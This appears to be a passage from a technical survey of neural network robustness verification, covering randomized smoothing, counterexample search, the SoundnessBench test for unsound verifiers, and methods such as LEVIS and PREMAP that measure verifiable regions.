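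Only the noise along the direction of the shift matters for this network. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the share of "cat" answers to be p, the boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the shift, it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, and the share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and chooses the class that the network assigns most often. Suppose the network assigns that class to a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. If the image then changes by a Euclidean distance r, even the worst network with the same p still assigns the class to more than half of the noisy copies, provided r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limit is called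 the certified radius, and it holds for every network with that p. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. A typical setting allows a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high, in which case the certificate may be wrong. Among 10,000 certified pictures, one should expect up to ten with limits that are too high. Verifiers like α,β-CROWN don't have this source of error.

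The number of samples also limits the radius, because p might be slightly below 1 even if every noisy copy is classified as "cat". The table shows the best possible result at the 0.1% setting.

| Noisy copies, all labelled "cat" | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

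Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. The sampling also has to be repeated every time someone uses the classifier, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the image.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius is the best possible for a given p, and applied the method to ImageNet with 100,000 samples per picture. They chose the best of several noise levels for each radius. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so if all of them change equally, a Euclidean distance of r allows each to change by r/√150528, or about r/388. The middle column shows this change for each radius.

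| Euclidean radius | Change per value if all change equally | Certified accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.66/255 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.31/255 | 19% |
| 3 | 1.97/255 | 12% |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a guarantee with radius 1 covers a change of less than one brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly over the whole picture. It also covers larger changes to a small part of the picture, such as one value going from 0 to 1 or 100 values each changing by 0.1.

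In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy to 71% at a radius of 0.5. They used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This meant they could use an ordinary classifier that had not been trained on noisy pictures.

### What limits the radius

Researchers have mostly increased the share of images they can certify at a given radius, rather than the radius itself. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of about 50% at a radius of 2/255 and 32% at 8/255. The networks in the 2026 report reach 66% and 35.5% at the same radii, gains of about 16 and 3.5 percentage points.

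Faster verifiers would certify few more images at the larger radius, 8/255. When the standard network for this radius classifies an image correctly but the verifier doesn't certify it, the cause is very rarely a timeout. For about 20% of the test set, the network gives the right label but the ball contains a counterexample, so only a better network could make those images certifiable.

Networks without certified training can fail at even smaller radii. One competition benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. It tests nine images at ε of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently measured in brightness steps. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances and proved robustness for none. So at least seven of the nine images had a counterexample even at the smallest ε.

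In randomised smoothing, the guaranteed radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise hides more of the picture. Guaranteeing an ImageNet classifier against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

As ε grows, the ball eventually includes images that should have a different label, as in the example of the shifted cat. This must happen by ε = 127.5/255, because a uniformly mid-grey image is within that distance of every image. The grey image therefore lies in every ball, but it can have only one label.

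For real photographs the limit is lower. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differed by about 0.21, or 54 brightness steps, in at least one value. The balls around those two images overlap once ε exceeds half of that, about 27/255, and no classifier can then keep the right label throughout both. At 54/255, each ball would contain the other image.

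The usual ε of 8/255 is well below these limits, so overlap between the classes in the dataset can't explain a certified accuracy of 35%. But 27/255 is only an upper limit on a reasonable ε. A ball around a blurry picture of a cat may contain a picture that people would call a dog, even if the ball is far too small to reach any dog in the dataset. Since ε is the same for every pixel, the most sensitive combination of pixels also limits the size of the whole ball. Boxes with unequal sides relax this restriction.

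## SoundnessBench and the search for counterexamples inside small balls

Most verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because running a network on a few thousand inputs takes much less computation than bounding its outputs over a whole ball. Finding a counterexample shows that the property is false, but a failed search doesn't settle whether it is true, because even a tiny ball contains far more inputs than any search can try.

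Search and bound propagation both give limits on the smallest lead that the correct class has anywhere in the ball. Every input in the ball has a lead at least that large, so the smallest lead found by search is an upper limit. Bound propagation gives a lower limit, which must be above zero for a proof. Suppose the upper limit is 0.2 and the lower limit is −0.5. More searching may reduce the 0.2, but it can't complete the proof because it doesn't change the lower limit.

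SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling alone, was often wrong on one benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. The benchmark had 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the questions, while SobolBox found them for 215, according to Kaulen and colleagues. When the judges allowed for small rounding differences, about 400 of SobolBox's reports that a property was true were wrong.

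### Gradient search

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each input would reduce the lead, moves each input slightly in that direction, and pulls any input that has left the ball back to the edge. After a set number of steps, it restarts from another random point. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues compared with DLV, takes a single step of this kind.

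PGD uses only the slope at its current point. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and the lead is 0.2 + x/2 except in a dip 0.002 wide near x = 0.9, where it falls below zero. A few ReLUs can make such a dip. From almost any starting point, PGD follows the slope down to x = 0, where the lead is 0.2, and stops. A random start has a 1 in 500 chance of landing in the dip.

Random restarts help much less when a network has many inputs than when it has one. If the starting points that lead to a counterexample span half the range of each of 75 inputs, a random start is one of them with probability 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³.

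### Exact search and the nearest counterexample

An exact search can use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets one binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver then finds the true minimum of the lead over the ball. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y would be u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line that linear bound propagation uses. Requiring a to be a whole number makes the encoding exact, but also slow, because the solver has to branch on the binary variables.

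The same program can minimise the distance from the original picture, under the condition that the lead is zero or less. This gives the nearest counterexample. If it lies at distance r, every ball around the picture with a smaller radius is free of counterexamples, and every larger ball contains one. So r is also the limit on the size of the ball that anyone can verify around that picture. (Moving the centre can allow a larger ball.)

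A complete verifier can find r by bisection. If r lies between 0 and 0.1, seven runs narrow it to an interval shorter than 0.001. When neither the search nor the proof is complete, there is a gap between the radius the verifier can prove and the distance of the closest counterexample it has found, as there was for DeepGame.

### Complementarity constraints and E-Globe

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches without binary variables. It writes the input to each unstable neuron as z = p − q, where p and q are at least zero and p × q = 0. The last condition, called a complementarity constraint, requires at least one of them to be zero. If z is 0.3, then p is 0.3 and q is 0. If z is −0.3, then p is 0 and q is 0.3. In both cases p equals ReLU(z), so the encoding is exact.

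All the variables are now continuous, and a solver for smooth nonlinear problems can adjust them together. Any solution describes a real run of the network, so its lead is a valid upper limit on the smallest lead. But like PGD, the solver can get stuck at a local minimum. Li and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, the solution has the smallest lead among inputs with the same on/off pattern, provided that no unstable neuron ends up with both p and q at zero. An input with a different pattern could still have a smaller lead.

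They tested the search on small networks with two hidden layers, each of 50 neurons for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average gap between each method's limit and the smallest lead, over 10 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images.

| Dataset | Radius | PGD (upper limit) | E-Globe (upper limit) | α-CROWN (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | – | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | – | 0.43 | 35.5 |
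| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.0005 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.003 | – |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD. Its search took an average of 0.002 seconds per image, so it can't have been thorough. Every input PGD tries also gives a valid upper limit, but Li and colleagues counted one only when PGD found a counterexample, which happened on 21% of the images at radius 0.01 and 42% at 0.03.

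The advantage over the mixed-integer program is clearer. On MNIST at radius 0.1, E-Globe's search took 1.4 seconds and the exact solver took 161. On CIFAR-10 images with more than about 120 binary variables, the exact solver was typically a hundred times slower, and many of its runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds. (For those images, the reference value in the table may not be the true minimum.)

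E-Globe still needs a lower limit to prove that a ball is safe. It gets one from β-CROWN and branch and bound, and stops when the upper and lower limits are close enough. On one image that took the exact solver over 2,000 seconds, the search came close to the minimum in the first few rounds, and nearly all the later progress came from raising the lower limit. Better search therefore makes it faster to reject unsafe balls but does little to speed up proofs for safe ones.

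### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

When no search finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether a verifier's proof is false. ACT's transformer proofs had this problem. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every instance of the same benchmark, and the organisers learned only later that these proofs were unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for this situation, *SoundnessBench*. (This Zhou is not the Zhou of *Clip-and-Verify*.) They trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks would miss but whose positions they knew. Any verifier that reports a proof for a ball containing one of these counterexamples must be wrong.

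Each input is a random list of 10 numbers or a random 5 by 5 image with one or three colour channels, and its label is chosen at random from two. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 such inputs, surrounded by non-overlapping balls of radius 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the balls they planted a counterexample near a corner, shifting every coordinate of the input by at least 98% of the radius. They planted none in the other ten, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

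Training then had two conflicting aims, to make the network give the planted point the wrong label and to make it give the right label to every point that PGD could find in any of the balls. Ordinary adversarial training failed because correcting the network on the newest attack points undid earlier corrections. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds for each ball and trained on all of them. They also stopped rewarding the wrong label once it led by 0.01, since a larger lead made the planted point easier to find.

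In repeated runs on four network settings, training with both changes hid six to ten of the ten planted counterexamples. It hid none when it used only the newest attack points, and about one on average without the cap on the lead.

Zhou and colleagues accepted a planted counterexample as hidden only after attacking its ball with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Across 26 networks, 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples passed this test. In two networks examined more closely, the distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled point averaged 0.00026 in one and 0.00073 in the other, so the pockets of wrong answers were extremely thin.

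### Which verifiers gave false proofs

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the networks, with 100 seconds per ball. Three gave false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten balls with planted counterexamples when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, of which 19 were on vision transformers and ten on a network with tanh neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response instead of a kink.

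The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library's calculation was correct only for patches that sit side by side, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, for the test networks, where the patches were arranged differently. The library's developers fixed the bug, and the fix was incorporated into both verifiers. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the optimiser Gurobi.

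The competition normally detects mistakes by comparing the tools' answers. Here two of the leading tools gave the same wrong answer because they shared code, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but this is weak evidence that they are sound, because a verifier can't give a false proof for a network if it proves nothing about it. Neither could handle the transformers, and neither proved any property of the networks with average pooling, even for the balls without planted counterexamples.

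The test is also fairly insensitive. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the ball and the bounds on the neurons. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only after they shrank them by 26% to 50%, so a bug that makes bounds 10% too narrow could easily go unnoticed.

### SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, all of which have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and gave 12 false proofs. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, found none and gave 18 false proofs.

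α,β-CROWN's perfect result needs some caution, because its own team proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT's false proofs must have a different cause from the earlier ones, since the competition network has no average pooling. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain them.

The official scoring treated all 30 false proofs as correct. It accepted a counterexample only if the input violated the property, with no tolerance, when the judges ran it on their own machine. When the judges recounted with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, NeuralSAT's score on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500 and CORA's fell from 180 to −2,700. Kaulen and colleagues plan to look into using the known answers in future competitions.

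### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

The judges introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Processors round differently, so a lead very close to zero can be positive on one and negative on another. The organisers had not seen this problem in earlier competitions.

Both ways of counting can be wrong. Rounding can make a real counterexample fail the check when there is no tolerance, while a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ means that an input that only comes close to violating the property counts against a correct proof. PyRAT's developers designed it to keep its bounds sound despite rounding, but two of its proofs, both on image classifiers for indoor robots, count as wrong when the tolerance is used, and it is unclear whether they are.

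Sound rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, keeps a verifier's own arithmetic from making the bounds too narrow. It doesn't account for how the deployed network rounds, and Szász and colleagues exploited this in the networks they built to mislead verifiers.

A safety margin can usually account for rounding error. If rounding can change each score by at most 10⁻⁵, a proof that the lead stays above 10⁻⁴ throughout the ball also shows that the lead stays positive in the deployed network. This requires first establishing the rounding limit for the particular hardware, and the usual competition properties include no such margin.

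Bugs need a different remedy, which is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition, but most tools can't do it yet.

### Boxes in which every point is a counterexample

The planted counterexamples lie in very thin regions, but networks can also give wrong answers across large regions. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used a verifier to prove that some boxes of inputs contain only counterexamples. They proved the usual property, with the wrong label in place of the right one.

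Their method, PARADE, first runs an attack many times and draws a box around the counterexamples it finds. This box usually also contains correctly classified images, so the proof that every image in it is misclassified fails. The failed attempt still produces a linear lower bound on how far the wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's, and this bound shows where in the box the proof fails. A linear program then trims the sides to remove most of those parts while keeping the total width as large as possible. The bounds get tighter as the box shrinks, and PARADE repeats these steps until the proof succeeds.

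It succeeded for 193 of 194 combinations of an image and a wrong label. The table gives the median number of distinct images in a box.

| Network | Radius of the attack | Images in the box |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 10¹²¹ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 10¹³⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 10⁵⁷³ |

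These numbers are less impressive than they look, because images have so many pixels. If 1,900 of an image's 3,072 values can each take two brightness levels and the rest are fixed, the box contains about 10⁵⁷³ images. The whole ball of radius 0.008 allows five levels per value, which makes about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, so the verified box covers only a tiny fraction of the ball.

Dimitrov and colleagues also verified boxes of rotations, scalings and other geometric changes. For one CIFAR-10 network, the median box of this kind contained more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images.

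Dimitrov and colleagues compared these boxes with 24 regions that an earlier method had judged adversarial by sampling. On average, 95.5% of the samples in a region were counterexamples. They then sampled only a smaller box, with sides a tenth as long, at the corner of each region closest to the original image. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of these samples were counterexamples, and in nine regions none were. Sampling can therefore be misleading about where a network fails as well as where it is safe.

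### Counterexamples that are not errors

A counterexample to local robustness isn't always a mistake. If a sloppy 0 already looks a little like a 6, a small change may turn it into something that a person would also call a 6.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for it. Since no expert could look at thousands of images, they used a panel of other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. They then collected counterexamples from α,β-CROWN for three networks on each dataset.

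Over all the MNIST networks and radii, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples were false positives, or 5.7%. On CIFAR-10 it was 75 of 2,231, or 3.4%. (The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first network and radius for each dataset.)

The panel missed many cases. Afzal and colleagues checked the counterexamples for one network on each dataset by hand. They found 79 false positives out of 695 on MNIST, or 11.4% (the paper reports 12.86%), and 35 out of 615 on CIFAR-10, or 5.7%.

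On MNIST, the panel counted 94 false positives at radius 0.03 and 96 at 0.05, while the total number of counterexamples rose from 1,348 to 1,972. The number of false positives barely changed even though larger balls reach further towards other classes, probably because a fixed set of digits is ambiguous from the start and already has counterexamples in the smaller ball.

Afzal and colleagues also changed the property so that the network may give any label the panel accepts for the original picture. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, this reduced false positives to 3.2% of the counterexamples. Across all the MNIST networks and radii, proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682. They conclude that standard local robustness can be too strict. This is true for some digits, but proofs rose by only 7%, and most of the counterexamples at these radii were real errors.

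## LEVIS and PREMAP: computing how large the verifiable region is

Most verifiers take the region as given and return one answer for all of it. A single counterexample makes the answer "no", even if the property holds almost everywhere else. Some methods instead look for the largest set of inputs on which they can prove the property.

### Boxes with unequal sides

An ε-ball gives every pixel the same room, so the most sensitive pixels limit all the others. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give each input its own half-width εⱼ. (This Liu is not the Liu of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.) They maximise the product

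ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ,

which is proportional to the volume of the box, on the condition that bound propagation still proves the label throughout the box.

Suppose a network has two inputs and the correct class leads by 0.6. Moving the first input in the harmful direction reduces the lead by 3 per unit of distance, and moving the second reduces it by 1. The proof then requires 3ε₁ + ε₂ < 0.6, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the half-widths of the region. If the sides are equal, both half-widths can be almost 0.15. The area is largest near ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.3, where each input can reduce the lead by almost 0.3. Compared with the equal-sided region, the first half-width is a third smaller, the second is twice as large, and the area is a third larger.

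In a real network, how much widening one side weakens the final bound depends on all the other sides, because a wider box makes more neurons unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore differentiate the bound with respect to every εⱼ and adjust all the sides by gradient descent, with a penalty when the proof fails. This can leave the box slightly too large, so they then shrink it by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds. The guarantee depends only on that last proof, so it holds even if the optimisation is imprecise.

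The tests used fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a half-width of 0.03 is about four brightness steps. The last column is the ratio of the half-widths, raised to the power of the number of inputs.

| Dataset | Training | Equal half-width | Unequal half-widths (geometric mean) | Gain in volume, roughly |
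|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.031 | 0.035 | 10⁴² |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.051 | 0.140 | 10³⁴⁷ |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.013 | 0.014 | 10¹⁷ |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 0.021 | 0.031 | 10¹³¹ |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 10¹⁵⁸⁰ |
| SVHN | adversarial | 0.005 | 0.028 | 10²²⁰⁰ |

Adversarial training adds counterexamples to the training data, in this case with changes of up to 0.1. In the resulting MNIST network, some pixels had half-widths of up to 0.4. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such networks learn to ignore irrelevant pixels.

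The side lengths can also be drawn as a picture. For an adversarially trained network that tells a 1 from a 7, the sides were short near the top of the image, where only the 7 has a horizontal stroke, and long along the vertical stroke that both digits share. For a network trained without adversarial training, the picture looked like noise.

The side lengths depended more on the network than on the image. Across pairs of MNIST test images, the lists of side lengths had an average cosine similarity of 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one. Two random lists of 784 positive numbers have a similarity of about 0.75. A linear classifier would have a similarity of exactly 1, because its best half-widths are always inversely proportional to its weights. A short side may mean that the pixel matters, but it can also mean that the bounds are loose in that direction.

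### LEVIS: moving the centre

A box with unequal sides is still centred on the original input, so a nearby counterexample on one side forces the box to be narrow in that direction, even if there is plenty of room on the other side. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the centre move.

LEVIS starts with an exact search for the counterexample nearest to the centre. The distance to that counterexample is the radius of the largest safe ball around the centre. LEVIS then looks for further counterexamples along chosen lines through the centre. The first version, LEVIS-α, finds one on each side of the centre along n perpendicular lines, where n is the number of inputs. It moves the centre to the average of these 2n points and repeats the process until the radius stops changing.

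For example, suppose the safe inputs form a rectangle 10 wide and 4 high, and the search starts at (2, 1). The largest square centered there has a half-width of 1. The vertical line through this point leaves the rectangle at y = 0 and y = 4, and the horizontal line leaves it at x = 0 and x = 10. The average of the four exit points is (3.5, 1.5), where a square with a half-width of 1.5 fits. Each round halves the distance to the middle of the rectangle, where the largest square has a half-width of 2 and touches both the top and the bottom.

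In a box-shaped region with n inputs, each round moves the centre only 1/n of the remaining distance. For a 784-pixel image, a round would take 1,568 searches and move the centre about 0.1% of the way. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small regions and report its results only for a network with three inputs.

That network predicts how much power three generators should produce, given the demand at three points of a small test grid. The property to verify is that each output stays within its generator's limits. Around the usual demand of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, the largest safe cube had a half-width of 16.2 megawatts, compared with 4.5 megawatts for a guarantee from a Lipschitz constant. The training data varied each demand by 10%, or at most 12.5 megawatts, so the cube contains all of it. Moving the centre gave radii 3 to 9 times those of the baselines.

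The paper's main theorem states that for any bounded safe region, LEVIS-α converges to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places. The proof in the appendix also assumes that the region is convex, which the safe set of a ReLU network usually isn't. Chehade and colleagues note there that two convex parts joined by a narrow neck could make the ball's centre oscillate forever, though they expect this to be rare. A ball that touches the boundary in two places also isn't necessarily the largest that fits, since even a small ball near the tip of a wedge can touch both sides.

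LEVIS-β tries to cover the whole safe set with many balls. From the current centre, it finds the nearest counterexample in some direction and places a new centre on the line towards it, just inside the surface of the current ball. If an earlier ball contains the new centre, LEVIS-β keeps moving the new centre halfway towards the counterexample until no earlier ball contains it. The new centre is always safe, because it comes before the first counterexample on that line. When the balls become too small, the search restarts from a random safe point.

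The square around (5, 2) covers 40% of the rectangle. LEVIS-β would then move right and place the next centre at about (8.5, 2), where a square with a half-width of 1.5 fits. Together the two squares cover 63%, but they leave gaps in the corners that only smaller squares can fill. The same thing happened on the power grid, where LEVIS-β found 52 cubes with half-widths from 0.1 to 23.6 and a median of only 0.42. The largest cube has about 177,000 times the volume of the median one. Chehade and colleagues don't report what share of the safe set the 52 cubes cover.

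On MNIST, most of the balls had radii below 0.07. With 784 inputs, covering the safe set would take far too many balls to compute, so these balls are only a sample of the set.

### When the faster solver is exact

For images, Chehade and colleagues replace the exact search with a faster one that uses the same complementarity constraints as E-Globe. A solver for smooth problems first finds a nearby counterexample, which determines whether most neurons are on or off. A small mixed-integer program then decides the on/off states of only the neurons that the first step left at exactly zero.

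The paper gives the speed-up as "up to 6×", but its table shows 7.8× on MNIST (from 10.5 seconds to 1.3) and 2.9× on CIFAR-10 (from 17.5 seconds to 6.0). The networks are small. The paper counts 894 neurons, which for MNIST must include the 784 inputs and ten outputs, leaving 100 hidden neurons.

The faster search keeps the exact guarantee only if the neurons it has fixed stay in the same state throughout the ball. If one of them switches, there may be a closer counterexample with a different on/off pattern, in which case the computed radius is too large and the "safe" ball contains that counterexample. In the tests, the result differed from the exact one by 0.004 on MNIST and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10. These small differences show that the condition doesn't always hold. Checking the ball with a complete verifier at the end would restore the guarantee.

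### PREMAP: inner and outer approximations

Balls and boxes fit most safe sets poorly. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses polytopes, which are regions with flat faces in any direction. It approximates the preimage, the set of all inputs in a box that the network maps to the required outputs. The inner approximation contains only safe inputs, and the outer approximation contains every safe input in the box.

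Both approximations come directly from linear bounds. In the two-input example from the first section, let the property be that the output is at most 1. A hand calculation shows that this holds where x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, which is 37.5% of the unit square. The linear upper bound from that section, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, is at most 1 wherever 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so every input in this triangle is guaranteed to be safe. The triangle is the inner approximation and covers 16.7% of the square. The output is also always at least x₁ + x₂, so any input with x₁ + x₂ above 1 is unsafe. The outer approximation is the remaining 50% of the square. Splitting on the one unstable neuron makes both bounds exact, so both approximations then cover exactly the 37.5% of the square that is safe.

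An ordinary verifier would only return a counterexample here. PREMAP proves that the network is right on 37.5% of the region and, using the outer approximation, that it is wrong on the rest.

With larger networks, PREMAP has to choose what to split, so it draws random inputs in each piece and uses them to estimate how much of the safe set that piece's polytope misses. It then splits the piece whose polytope misses the most, either on an input or on a neuron. It also adjusts the slopes α to maximise the polytope's volume, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them to raise the worst-case bound. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep a valid approximation.

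The table shows inner approximations for three controllers and an MNIST classifier. The target was to cover 75% of the safe set. Pixels in the patches could take any value from black to white.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Share of the safe set | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 76% | 66 | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 75% | 97 | 76 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 8 | 75% | 677 | 590 s |
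| MNIST, every pixel ±0.07 | 784 | 76% | 40 | 29 s |
| MNIST, every pixel ±0.09 | 784 | 75% | 563 | 366 s |
| MNIST, 4×4 patch in the centre | 16 | 43% | 678 | 514 s |
| MNIST, 7×7 patch in the corner | 49 | 86% | 7 | 6 s |
| MNIST, 8×7 patch in the corner | 56 | 21% | 954 | 677 s |

The number of inputs does not reliably predict difficulty. Sixteen central pixels with full ranges were harder than all 784 pixels with narrow ranges, probably because they made more neurons unstable. Adding one row to the corner patch had a similar effect.

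These percentages are shares of the safe set, which may itself be a small part of the region. For some tasks, Zhang and colleagues also give the share of the whole region. They showed in 5.6 seconds that a network for avoiding vertical collisions gives the correct advice on 90.8% of the volume of a box with three varying inputs. Reaching 90% took 12 seconds for the cart and 429 seconds for the moon lander. The remaining tenth may contain counterexamples, safe inputs that PREMAP failed to prove safe, or both.

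The polytopes are proved safe, but their volumes are estimated from random samples. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, added confidence intervals for these estimates. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

Their version, PREMAP2, also extends the method to convolutional networks, which are harder because they have many more neurons. The one they tested had 28,800 in its first layer alone. PREMAP2 splits first on the neurons whose straight-line bounds are loosest, and draws new samples when a piece has too few left. On traffic signs with random colour patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, it covered 90% of the safe set within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP and 13% for ProbSpec, which splits only on inputs.

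### Is volume a good measure?

In high dimensions, small differences in side length change the volume enormously. Going from ±0.06 to ±0.07 on an MNIST image multiplies the volume by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². Shortening every side of a 784-dimensional cube by 1% removes 99.96% of its volume. The gains of 10³⁴⁷ and more from unequal sides are therefore easier to interpret as half-widths that are on average 2.8 times as long.

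The ball can also contain counterexamples when the verified share is near 100%. Suppose the lead depends equally on 784 pixels, and moving every pixel halfway to its limit in the harmful direction brings the lead to zero. The ball then contains counterexamples well inside its surface. But in a random input from the ball, most of the changes cancel out, so fewer than one input in 10¹³⁰ is a counterexample, and random sampling will not find one in practice.

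In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds on an MNIST image with changes of up to 0.04. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of the ball "up to sampling error". This result is useful for assessing typical noise, but it doesn't settle whether any counterexample exists, which is what α,β-CROWN was checking, and an attacker needs only one.

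Uniform volume also weights every input in the region equally, however rarely it occurs. The collision-avoidance network could be right on 90.8% of the box while most real encounters fall in the other 9.2%.

Björklund and colleagues address this by weighting each sample, so that PREMAP2 measures the probability of the safe set instead of its volume. They used a statistical model of a population to check a network that predicts high incomes from five variables. On average over repeated runs, the network predicted high incomes for between 51.1% and 53.2% of women and between 66.9% and 68.5% of men, so the gap is between 13.7 and 17.4 percentage points. They conclude that the gap always exceeds the threshold of 15 points, but these averages don't establish that.

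Weighting inputs requires knowing how likely each one is. A probability model of five variables can be estimated from census data, but nobody has a reliable one for photographs. The estimates also become unreliable if the likely inputs occupy a small part of the box, because uniform samples will mostly miss them.

### Guarantees for most of a region

Other methods compute bounds that are not guaranteed to hold. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, run random inputs from the ball through the network and record the lowest and highest value at each neuron. They then compute linear bounds as if these values were the true limits.

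Sampled ranges can be much narrower than proved ones, which makes the final bounds tighter. If a neuron adds 100 inputs that each lie between −1 and 1, its value can range from −100 to 100, but a few hundred random samples rarely go much beyond 20 in either direction. At a confidence of at least 99%, the method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from ordinary verifiers and up to 2.3 times as large as those from randomised smoothing.

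The guarantee is weaker than either of theirs, however, because it doesn't cover every input in the ball. With confidence ψ, the bounds hold for at least a fraction R of inputs drawn uniformly from the ball. If R is 0.99, up to 1% of the ball may violate the bounds. Counterexamples are likely to be in that 1% because they tend to push neurons to unusual values.

Marzari and colleagues calculate the confidence for a single neuron as 1 − Rⁿ with n samples, so 459 samples are enough for 99% confidence at R = 0.99. This is the standard formula for one limit. For the lowest and highest values together, 459 samples give only about 94% confidence, and 662 are needed for 99%.

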